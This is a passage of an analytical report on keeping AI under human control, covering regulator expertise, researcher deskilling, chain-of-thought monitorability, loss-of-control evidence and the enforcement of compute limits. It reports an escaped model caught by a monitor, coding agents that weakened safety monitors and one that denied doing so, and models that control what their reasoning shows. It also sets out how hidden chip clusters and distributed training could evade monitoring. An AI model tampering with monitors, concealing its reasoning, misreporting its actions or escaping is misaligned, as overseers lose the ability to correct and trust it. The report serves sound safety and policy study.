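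Regulators also need to keep doing some of the difficult technical work themselves. The British institute's attacks on models give its staff direct experience of how safeguards fail, while the FAA had too few engineers to examine much of what Boeing's representatives approved. In AI, that experience goes out of date quickly. Staff who come from companies for a few years bring recent knowledge, so some turnover may be healthier than lifelong careers, as long as new people keep coming. Hiring from companies also creates conflicts of interest, and not many experts will make the choice that Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, made when he sold his shares in Anthropic after joining. The company's value has since risen enormously.

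Access works best when the regulator can decide for itself what to look at. Resident nuclear inspectors can choose what they examine, but the FAA learned about MCAS largely from what Boeing chose to emphasise. Rotating inspectors regularly makes capture less likely, and a second group of inspectors with a different employer, such as INPO or an insurer, may notice problems the first group has got used to. Two groups can still miss a serious fault, as happened at Davis-Besse.

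An agency also has to act on what its experts find. FAA managers overruled their specialists, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors identified many problems but did not force the bank to fix them. Experts who expect their bosses to ignore them have less reason to stay, so an agency that lacks the authority or will to act on their findings can eventually lose their knowledge as well.

Neither AI institute can yet compel a company to hand over a model, so both depend on companies' cooperation. The British institute has money and skilled staff, while the American one is short of money and stable leadership. In June, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved Obernolte's bill to establish the American institute in law and authorise funding for it. The bill would make the institute harder to abolish, but Congress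 would still have to provide the money each year. Either institute may also lose access to models when its findings would be most inconvenient for companies, because they can refuse to cooperate.

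## Can people still understand and check AI research that AI carries out?

Regulators can hire engineers who learned about AI by building it, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. But AI is taking over some of that work, so future engineers may get less practice. Other technologies rarely have this effect. A new airliner may be too complicated for an inspector to follow, but people still design its replacement.

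Researchers learn a lot from the tedious parts of their work. Someone who runs an experiment by hand sees the attempts that fail, and may notice that a result looks good only because the test was broken. If an agent runs the experiment, the researcher gets a summary and saves a day. This is usually worthwhile, but after a few years the researcher may be worse at noticing when a summary is wrong, and a new colleague may never have learned how.

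When a machine does the routine work, its operators get little practice, yet they have to take over when something unusual happens, which is when they need the most skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants. She also noticed that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had first learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience. AI companies may be in a similar position now, since most of the people who check agents' code learned to program before agents could do it for them.

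### How much of the research does AI do?

OpenAI published some of the most detailed figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, its agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

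These figures are estimates that AI helped to make. OpenAI explained in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may include many of the tasks people would find hardest to check. It updated the method for the November comparison and warned that researchers may also have changed what they assign. If researchers have learned which tasks agents are good at, the success rate could rise without any improvement in the agents, but if they now assign harder work, the figures understate the improvement.

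OpenAI's researchers use agents far more than they used to. Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' total working time. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every day a person worked. Asked a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents.

People still set the research priorities, and planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI also found that, over six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. But colleagues are using some ways of sharing knowledge less. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell this year, and one team stopped holding them. This probably saves everyone time, but experienced engineers also use these sessions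 to learn what is going wrong.

Google DeepMind's figures suggest that people do more of the work there. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab had found no significant speed-up in its overall progress. The 88% figure is weak evidence of how well those people understood the code, because it may count someone who gives an agent one instruction the same as someone who rewrites half of its work. It is also hard to compare with OpenAI's 46%, since Google DeepMind counted code changes and OpenAI counted tasks.

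A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term loosely to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could help in this way without speeding up overall progress, for example if the remaining problems are getting harder. The October report is better evidence on speed because the lab had measured it.

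In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that influential forecasts are far too high. Forecasters often extrapolate from benchmarks that estimate how long a task an AI system can complete. At a success rate of 80%, Naam found that the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks agents could handle inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. Benchmark tasks tend to have clear goals and automatic scoring, while real research often has neither. In an update from METR, the evaluation organisation that runs the best-known of these benchmarks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described the abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

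*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests judgment about what experiments to run, which might seem the part of research that people would keep longest. It compares models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or the expert designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, while the same coding agent runs the experiments, so programming skill should not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. Models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

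Eight tasks is a small sample, and a comparison like this needs problems where everyone can agree what counts as a better result. Deciding whether a safety method will work on a future model is not such a problem. But the result makes it less likely that people will keep choosing experiments just because they are better at it than AI.

### Does delegating work make people worse at it?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

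The study was observational, however, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. The doctors may have missed more growths because they were busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures, so perhaps they had become less attentive when the software wasn't running.

Randomized experiments give firmer evidence about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete programming tasks with a code library they didn't know. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. The assistant did not make people significantly faster. People who asked it for explanations tended to learn more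 than those who let it write everything, but they chose to use it that way and may have been more curious to begin with.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) found something similar among nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with a chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students who practised without one, but then did 17% worse on an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed most of the harm. So whether people learn from AI depends partly on how it is designed to be used.

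Some skills also last better than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and switched off much of the automation. The pilots could still handle the controls well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and recognising that an instrument had failed. If AI researchers are similar, they might still remember how to write code long after they stop noticing when an experiment has gone wrong.

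None of these studies followed frontier AI researchers, and the comparison is imperfect. A doctor looks for the same few kinds of growth every day, whereas AI research changes so quickly that some of today's skills will soon be useless anyway. A researcher who stops writing code may also get better at designing experiments. The randomised studies still fit the worry about new researchers quite well, but the evidence that experts lose skills they already have is weaker.

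Airlines have a partial remedy. Pilots train regularly in simulators for emergencies they may never meet, and since 2013 the FAA has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. An AI company could likewise ask its researchers to repeat some of the agents' experiments without AI help. This would slow the researchers down, so a company in a close race has a reason not to do it.

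### Are AI systems becoming harder to monitor?

Even skilled reviewers need evidence of what an AI system did to check its research. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. One of the most useful kinds of evidence is the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. If an agent drops results that don't fit its conclusion, its final report may look fine, but its chain of thought may show that it dropped them.

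People can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, far more easily than the billions of numbers inside the model. In July 2025, researchers from several AI companies and other organisations called this a new and fragile opportunity for safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They did not think monitoring would catch everything, but they wanted developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

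The AI Security Institute has evidence that the opportunity for oversight is shrinking. In May it published *Loss of Oversight*, in which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews and expected the foundations of oversight to erode without intervention. The institute then tracked these foundations while testing models before release. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

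In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute explained that models can solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. This makes a clean chain of thought less reassuring, although it doesn't mean that models usually hide their intentions, since a model that can control its reasoning on request may never do so otherwise. The institute does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

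OpenAI found much the same thing when it studied its own training methods. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) measured how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training (those with lower perplexity) could do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over what they wrote. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

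Developers lower perplexity because it makes models better at nearly everything. The LessWrong writer draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence linking lower perplexity to chains of thought that are harder to monitor, and asked every frontier lab to publish its own figures. If the link holds, a company can't keep its models readable just by never training them to hide anything, because ordinary progress makes them harder to read. Pacing would then keep the chain of thought useful for longer while researchers look for a replacement, a benefit its supporters rarely mention.

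### How strong is the evidence for loss of control?

The difficulty of monitoring AI systems matters less if they are unlikely to resist control. An October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, covers 19 studies of eight properties that might lead an AI system to escape control, such as a tendency to deceive people strategically or to try to preserve itself. Three of the reviewers judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings were likely to apply outside the laboratory.

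They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", a rating of the strength of the evidence rather than the likelihood of loss of control. Six of the eight properties received the same rating. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, but it was unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or imitating patterns in an artificial test. Two studies of whether AI systems can copy themselves without help had conflicting results. No study scored highly on whether its findings apply to real use.

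On one property, situational awareness, the evidence leaned the other way, suggesting that models did not reliably know what they were or what situation they were in. But the studies only cover models available up to mid-2025. In the AI Security Institute's recent tests, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The older studies measured something slightly different, and a model might suspect that it is being tested in any situation. Still, the result suggests that this part of the review is already out of date.

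The Hugging Face attack also happened too late to be included in the studies in the review. It provides the kind of evidence they lacked because it happened outside the laboratory, though the agents were trying to find the answers to a test, not to gain power for its own sake. The reviewers doubt that researchers can ever responsibly get highly realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties. For example, the most convincing test of whether a model can escape permanently would be to let it try. A government that waits for strong evidence may therefore not get it until there is an accident.

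### Gradual disempowerment

The review leaves out cases in which people hand over control themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that humanity could permanently lose control this way even if no AI system ever rebels.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's cooperation. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it can't ignore them all for long. A company needs workers, who can strike or leave. If AI does most of this work more cheaply, these institutions can prosper without most people's cooperation. Elections and laws may survive, but ordinary people will have less to bargain with.

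This can happen without anyone intending it. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions that AI could make faster will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country may fall behind its rivals for the same reason. Losses in one area can also speed up losses in another. For example, if wealth moves to companies that employ hardly anyone, those companies can spend it on persuading governments not to interfere.

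Something like this could happen first inside the AI companies. The July statement by their employees carried weight partly because the companies need the people who signed it. A company whose agents can do most of the research has less to fear if its staff object or resign. So automating research could weaken one of the main sources of willingness to slow down, even if every agent does what the company wants.

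Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy, doubted the broader argument. Greenblatt did not see why people would end up powerless if each AI system reliably did what its owner wanted and making it reliable took little extra money or effort. People could ask their AI systems to warn them about what was happening and help them stop it. Greenblatt was more worried that a small group would use AI to seize power.

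Kulveit replied that answers like this often resemble a shell game, because they move the hard part of the problem somewhere else, in this case to the AI advisers. People might learn from an adviser that they are losing influence and still have no way to regain it, just as a worker with excellent legal advice may be unable to stop a factory from closing.

The historical evidence is mixed. Governments that live off oil revenue instead of taxes are often less accountable to their citizens, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and pensioners have a lot of political influence in many countries although most no longer work. The argument is more convincing for a safety agency or a research department than for civilisation as a whole, because an agency or department could replace most of its human reviewers within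 a few years.

### Could AI do the overseeing?

AI can also make overseers more capable. A monitoring system can read every log that thousands of agents produce, which no human team could do. One such system caught the escape of OpenAI's model in September. OpenAI says it is building an automated AI researcher partly because such a system can also do safety research. Carlsmith's plan for a slowdown also relies on AI to do much of the safety research.

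Using AI agents for safety research only works if people can tell good research from bad. Suppose a company's agents complete 100 safety studies and get half of them right. Reviewers who catch 90% of the bad studies, and never reject a good one, will accept 55 studies, of which 5 are wrong. If the reviewers lose some skill and catch only half of the bad studies, they will accept 75, of which 25 are wrong. The company would appear to be doing more safety research than before, but a third of it would be unreliable.

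Checking is much easier in some fields than in others. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and have a small program verify every step, so they don't have to trust whoever wrote it. Safety research has few tests like that. A method may stop today's models from deceiving people but fail on a more capable model, and researchers may not find out until they build that model. AI may therefore speed up work on capabilities, where progress is easier to measure, more than work on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, companies found it harder to hold back when safety progressed more slowly relative to capabilities.

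AI reviewers could help with the checking, but they may make the same mistakes as the agents. If two reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% will get past both. If they always miss the same actions, the second reviewer adds nothing. Two copies of one model are likely to miss many of the same actions. Models from different developers may overlap less, although they learn from much of the same text.

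Agents also must not be able to tamper with their monitors. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour, EconoTimes reported. The agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do so, and one then denied what it had done. A company that lets agents maintain its monitoring software needs another check that those agents can't change.

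Even good AI researchers won't reduce risk much if companies assign them to other work. OpenAI staff's work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. This is encouraging, though EconoTimes noted that the company attributed the rise to hiring, staff moving teams and the Hugging Face attack. Computing power tends to go wherever researchers can use it. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but researchers made up about 85% of the reduction by using more chips for other models. A company that slows one line of research will therefore have to decide how much of the freed computing power goes to safety.

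Someone also has to act on what the monitors find. In September a person had to stop the escaped model because the automatic shutdown failed. That person needed the authority to stop a valuable research job and enough understanding of the system to see that the alarm was real. Researchers are more likely to keep that understanding if they still run some experiments themselves.

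## How could governments lose the means to restrain AI?

A government might understand the dangers of AI and have both the legal authority and the will to restrain it, yet lack the means. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes fifteen ways this could happen. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In this paper, he asks only whether major governments would still have the means to restrain AI if they decided some years from now that it had become too dangerous.

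### What governments would have to control

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which Barnett co-wrote, sets out the kind of restraint he has in mind. It relies on a training compute threshold. Countries would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and runs above 10²² would need official approval. The limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times that many operations to train.

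To enforce the limit, governments would move AI chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor. Nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, anywhere else. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would also track new chips from the factory onwards, restrict research that makes AI more capable or training easier to hide, and let rival countries check that they were complying. People could go on using existing models.

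A government that only wanted to slow AI down, or to make developers use certain safety methods, would need much of the same machinery, because it would also have to know what companies were training. Barnett accepts that rules based on legal liability or companies' own safety reports need much less of it.

He sorts the fifteen ways of losing control into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

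| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Developers defeat the monitoring of chips | Governments cannot find existing chips; they cannot track new ones | |
| Thresholds | | Training spreads across many small sites; research restrictions fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training |
| Dangerous models | | | Somebody trains one; somebody releases one; a model spreads by itself |
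| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes | |

These ratings are Barnett's own judgments, and he attaches no dates or probabilities to them. Even a pathway rated "reversible" could have lasting consequences. He thinks eight of the other fourteen pathways, including a refusal to allow inspections, could lead directly to someone training a catastrophically dangerous model. If two countries settled a dispute over inspections after three years, a model that one of them had trained in the meantime would still exist.

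### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to track than chips that have already been sold, because only a few companies can supply them. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, only three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Barnett thinks new factories outside this supply chain are unlikely to appear soon.

The share of the world's AI computing power owned by five American companies rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to *Hyperscalers control most compute* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. But Barnett worries about the number of untracked chips rather than their share, and the total number of chips grew so fast that the number outside those five companies rose too.

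Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, but has identified the buildings that house just 15% of them, though it looked only for large sites.

Smuggling makes the records less reliable. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s there by the end of 2025. The true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The central estimate equals about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with illegally diverting billions of dollars' worth of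 Nvidia-powered servers to China, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026).

Smuggling would not necessarily ruin an agreement that China joined, because China's own police could look for the smuggled chips. The American government would still have to trust China's count of them.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight sets of proposals for enforcing an AI agreement. They concluded that enforcement would fail first at finding hidden chips. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In the test behind these estimates, software that searched satellite images found every data centre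 above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do much better, but the owners of those four sites were not trying to hide them.

A rough calculation shows what a hidden cluster could do. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. If hidden chips ran at half that speed, they would take this long to train a model:

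| Hidden chips (H100s) | How visible they are | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Two servers | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | One container | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Like a mid-sized commercial building | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Satellites usually find them | 28 hours | 4 months |

A project small enough to avoid detection by satellite could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations in under two weeks. Whether this matters depends on how much computing power a dangerous model needs. If such a model takes 10²⁶ operations, a secret project would need either thousands of chips or much more time.

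### How long would a threshold last?

A fixed threshold becomes more permissive as algorithms improve, as the section on delay explained. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ operations to train today, a hundred times the limit. If better methods divide that number by *g* every year, the margin lasts for

log(100) / log(*g*) years

Barnett cites estimates of *g* from 3 to 60. The margin lasts about 4.2 years if *g* is 3 and about 1.1 years if it is 60. After that, a company could train the dangerous model without breaking the limit, and the people with the hidden container could train it in four months instead of 32 years. Governments could lower the limit, but would then have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

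The two estimates measure somewhat different things. The lower one comes from a study of models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only the main stage of training. The higher one comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages. Its author, Aaron Scher, who also wrote the draft agreement with three others, found the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation and measured how fast that amount fell. The figure of 60 depends on how he weighted the levels. The median was 16, and he expected about 20 for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200.

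Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, which would make the margin last two years. Its plausible range runs from 2, which would make the margin last 6.6 years, to 50, which would make it last 1.2 years. Even this wide range may be wrong, because companies rarely say how much computation they used, and a model that does well on a test may not be as good at real work.

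Progress may also be slower under a limit than it has been so far. Epoch AI thinks much of the past progress came from better training data, some of which other models generated. Some improvements also help more as developers use more computing power. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If governments stopped developers from training larger models, this kind of progress would probably slow too.

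But progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would cut a hundredfold margin to about fourteenfold, perhaps before anyone outside the company that made it knew about it.

This is why the regime includes limits on research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could interview them regularly and might notice if several disappeared into a secret project. These interviews would be much less useful once AI can do the research, because a government can't interview every copy of a model. Researchers could also move to a country that refuses to cooperate.

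### Training in many places at once

Training normally takes place in one large data centre because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Newer methods let each group of chips work for longer between exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes one that cuts communication by a factor of 500 with only a small loss of performance. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn that training could become harder to detect and shut down, whether a developer links several data centres or volunteers pool their machines.

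Training across many small clusters would weaken the 16-chip rule. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s, each legal by itself, could reach 10²⁴ operations in about a week if the slow connections between them didn't reduce efficiency. In practice they would reduce it somewhat, and somebody would have to organise a hundred owners without being noticed.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest projects training AI over the internet were about a thousandth of the size of frontier projects. They had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier projects, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade because volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips.

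However, a threshold of 10²⁴ operations is far below the frontier. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters (its adjustable internal settings), trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Participants could join and leave freely, and used ordinary internet connections. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is about half the proposed limit and almost 50 times the level at which the regime would require approval. The participants had no reason to hide, so the project doesn't prove that a secret one would work.

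Governments could respond by limiting the total memory in an unmonitored cluster, or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Barnett doubts that monitoring traffic would catch a competent adversary.

Training-compute thresholds also miss the gains that models make from longer inference. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that this could undermine existing laws. For example, the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but this test may miss a smaller model that reasons for longer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats thresholds as a first filter for finding models that need closer examination. Thresholds are easier to defend as a filter than as a guarantee that every model below them is safe.

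### Why a dangerous model is so hard to take back

Barnett thinks governments have to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because controlling its use afterwards would be much harder. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. Once the model existed, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster that could hold a copy, instead of a small number of large data centres.

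Even under the 16-chip rule, people could probably run a leading open model on chips that nobody has to report. Barnett puts the weights of these models, the numbers that training produces, at about one terabyte, and sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total.

A developer that deleted its model could not prove that every copy was gone. Training leaves copies on many chips, and developers save versions along the way in case something fails. An inspector can watch an engineer erase a hundred disks but can't know whether somebody copied the weights to another disk the night before. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He would at least want rivals to be able to monitor the developer's chips afterward, though the weights might already be elsewhere.

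If a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people may download them, and nobody can recall the copies. Some of the model's abilities can also spread without the weights, because a rival can train its own model on that model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accuses the Chinese company MiniMax of collecting answers from Claude in more than 13 million exchanges. A model trained this way may be weaker than the original, but it takes much less computing power to make.

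Barnett's worst case is a dangerous model that can, without human help, find computing power, copy itself and resist shutdown. He cites a RAND study of extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics. These responses might fail, since some data centres have shielding, and would do enormous damage elsewhere.

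The regime lets people keep using existing models because Barnett assumes that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. But his definition also covers any model that can substantially help develop a dangerous one, or that somebody could modify to do so. Current models may not meet that definition yet. Still, agents already complete many of OpenAI's shorter research tasks unaided, so the assumption looks less secure than it did when Scher and colleagues wrote the draft agreement in 2025.

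### Getting rivals to accept inspection

All of this requires rivals, particularly the United States and China, to cooperate. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a paper on monitoring data centres, quotes Vice President JD Vance's response to a question about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too.

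Inspectors could check a commercial data centre fairly easily if its owner let them in. Military sites are much harder to check, because a country may refuse to show them to a rival even if they contain no AI chips, and the rival couldn't tell whether the country was hiding a secret project. If governments don't trust the devices that monitor chips, they could switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it. But they would then also lose the benefits of existing AI, which would make an agreement much less attractive.

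Barnett's precedent is the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust. This is encouraging for chips, which are physical objects made in a few factories, but less helpful for models, which, unlike missiles, can be copied onto a disk.

Lobbying and growing dependence on AI could also weaken governments' willingness to act, as earlier sections described. A war between the United States and China would probably rule out an agreement to restrain AI while it lasted, and would give both countries a strong reason to build more powerful AI. Even without a war, an agreement needs a way to punish cheating. Barnett thinks this might include military force in extreme cases, which leaders may be unwilling to threaten.

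The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says in *The closing window for AI governance* that meaningful cooperation may become feasible only after serious incidents. If so, governments face something close to the Collingridge dilemma, because an accident bad enough to persuade them to accept inspections might involve a model that inspections can no longer contain.

### How strong is the argument?

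Barnett takes both the regime and the highest estimate of algorithmic progress from his own institute, MIRI, which already wanted a halt. But most of the mechanisms don't depend on MIRI's view of the danger. A model's weights are easy to copy however dangerous the model is, and algorithmic progress at the more moderate rate Epoch AI estimates would still use up a hundredfold margin in two years.

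The argument is weaker if it is meant to cover every kind of restraint. A country could still make developers pay for the harm they cause, or stop a large company from selling a model, long after it could no longer find every cluster of 17 chips. Perfect enforcement matters most if a single secret project could cause a global catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to do serious but limited harm might be satisfied with enforcement that reaches only the ten largest developers.

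Governments may also be able to build what they need faster than Barnett fears. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests temporary measures that would limit what a data centre can send and receive. These might take about a year to put in place, and developers would probably need at least another year to find a way around them. That would give governments two years to prepare something better. The plan is much less promising if AI is already speeding up AI research.

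Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. Nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, or reliably measure whether a model could start developing dangerous successors by itself. He concludes that governments should act early. But the same uncertainty means nobody can tell whether governments have already lost the means to restrain AI or will keep them for another twenty years, and somebody could give the same warning every year without ever being clearly wrong. This uncertainty justifies cheap precautions better than expensive ones, which call for stronger evidence.

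### Acting early, and what it would cost

Barnett's recommendations are mostly of the cheaper kind, and none of them would stop AI development:

- Governments should find out where AI chips are, act against smuggling, and require new chips to prove their location in order to work.
- They should restrict exports of chip-making equipment, so that production stays in a few places.
- They should pay for research on monitoring that can tell training from inference and withstand attacks by a hostile state.
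- Developers should have to report their models' capabilities, incidents and hardware, with protection for employees who report problems. Governments could also station inspectors at AI companies permanently.
- The United States and China should start exchanging information, such as the locations of large data centres.

Some of the tools already exist in a weaker form. ForkLog reported that Nvidia has developed software that can verify where its chips are, but makes it optional for customers. Barnett wants the check to be always on, because a smuggler would switch off an optional one.

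Always-on tracking could have a drawback that he doesn't discuss. Foreign customers might worry that the American government could use the same mechanism to disable their chips, and they might look for another supplier. That would encourage other countries to build their own chip industries, which would make the supply chain less concentrated.

Barnett also wants to discourage sales of chips to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. This would keep the chips where governments can watch them. It would also give companies that already own most of the world's AI computing power more business and more control over who can do AI research. Elsewhere in the paper, he lists the growing influence of AI companies as a threat to restraint.

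The full regime would be far more expensive and intrusive. Scher and colleagues admit that it would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Governments would also have to monitor researchers who had done nothing wrong and ban some of their work. A university scientist might have to explain to an official why a more efficient training method was not a step towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to stop progress in algorithms from making the limits on chips ineffective.

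They also accept that a government could misuse these powers. They mainly reply that the present course is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. These examples show that such powers can exist in a democracy, but do little to show that they are safe. The United States and China would also initially run the draft agreement, so one of the two governments in charge would be authoritarian.

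Waiting could make the civil-liberties problem worse. While dangerous training needs thousands of specialised chips, governments can monitor data centres and leave everyone else alone. But Scher and colleagues expect that if algorithms keep improving, home computers will eventually be powerful enough for such training. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers, and don't think it would be right to try.

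## Which ways of pacing AI are proposed, and would they preserve control?

Most current proposals are milder than the agreement Scher and colleagues drafted. They would let companies keep building more capable models, but more slowly. Governments could limit the computing power companies use for improvements, the use of new models in AI research, the capability of models, or the risk a company may take. Whichever limit they choose, someone has to measure whether companies stay within it, and someone needs the power to stop a company that doesn't.

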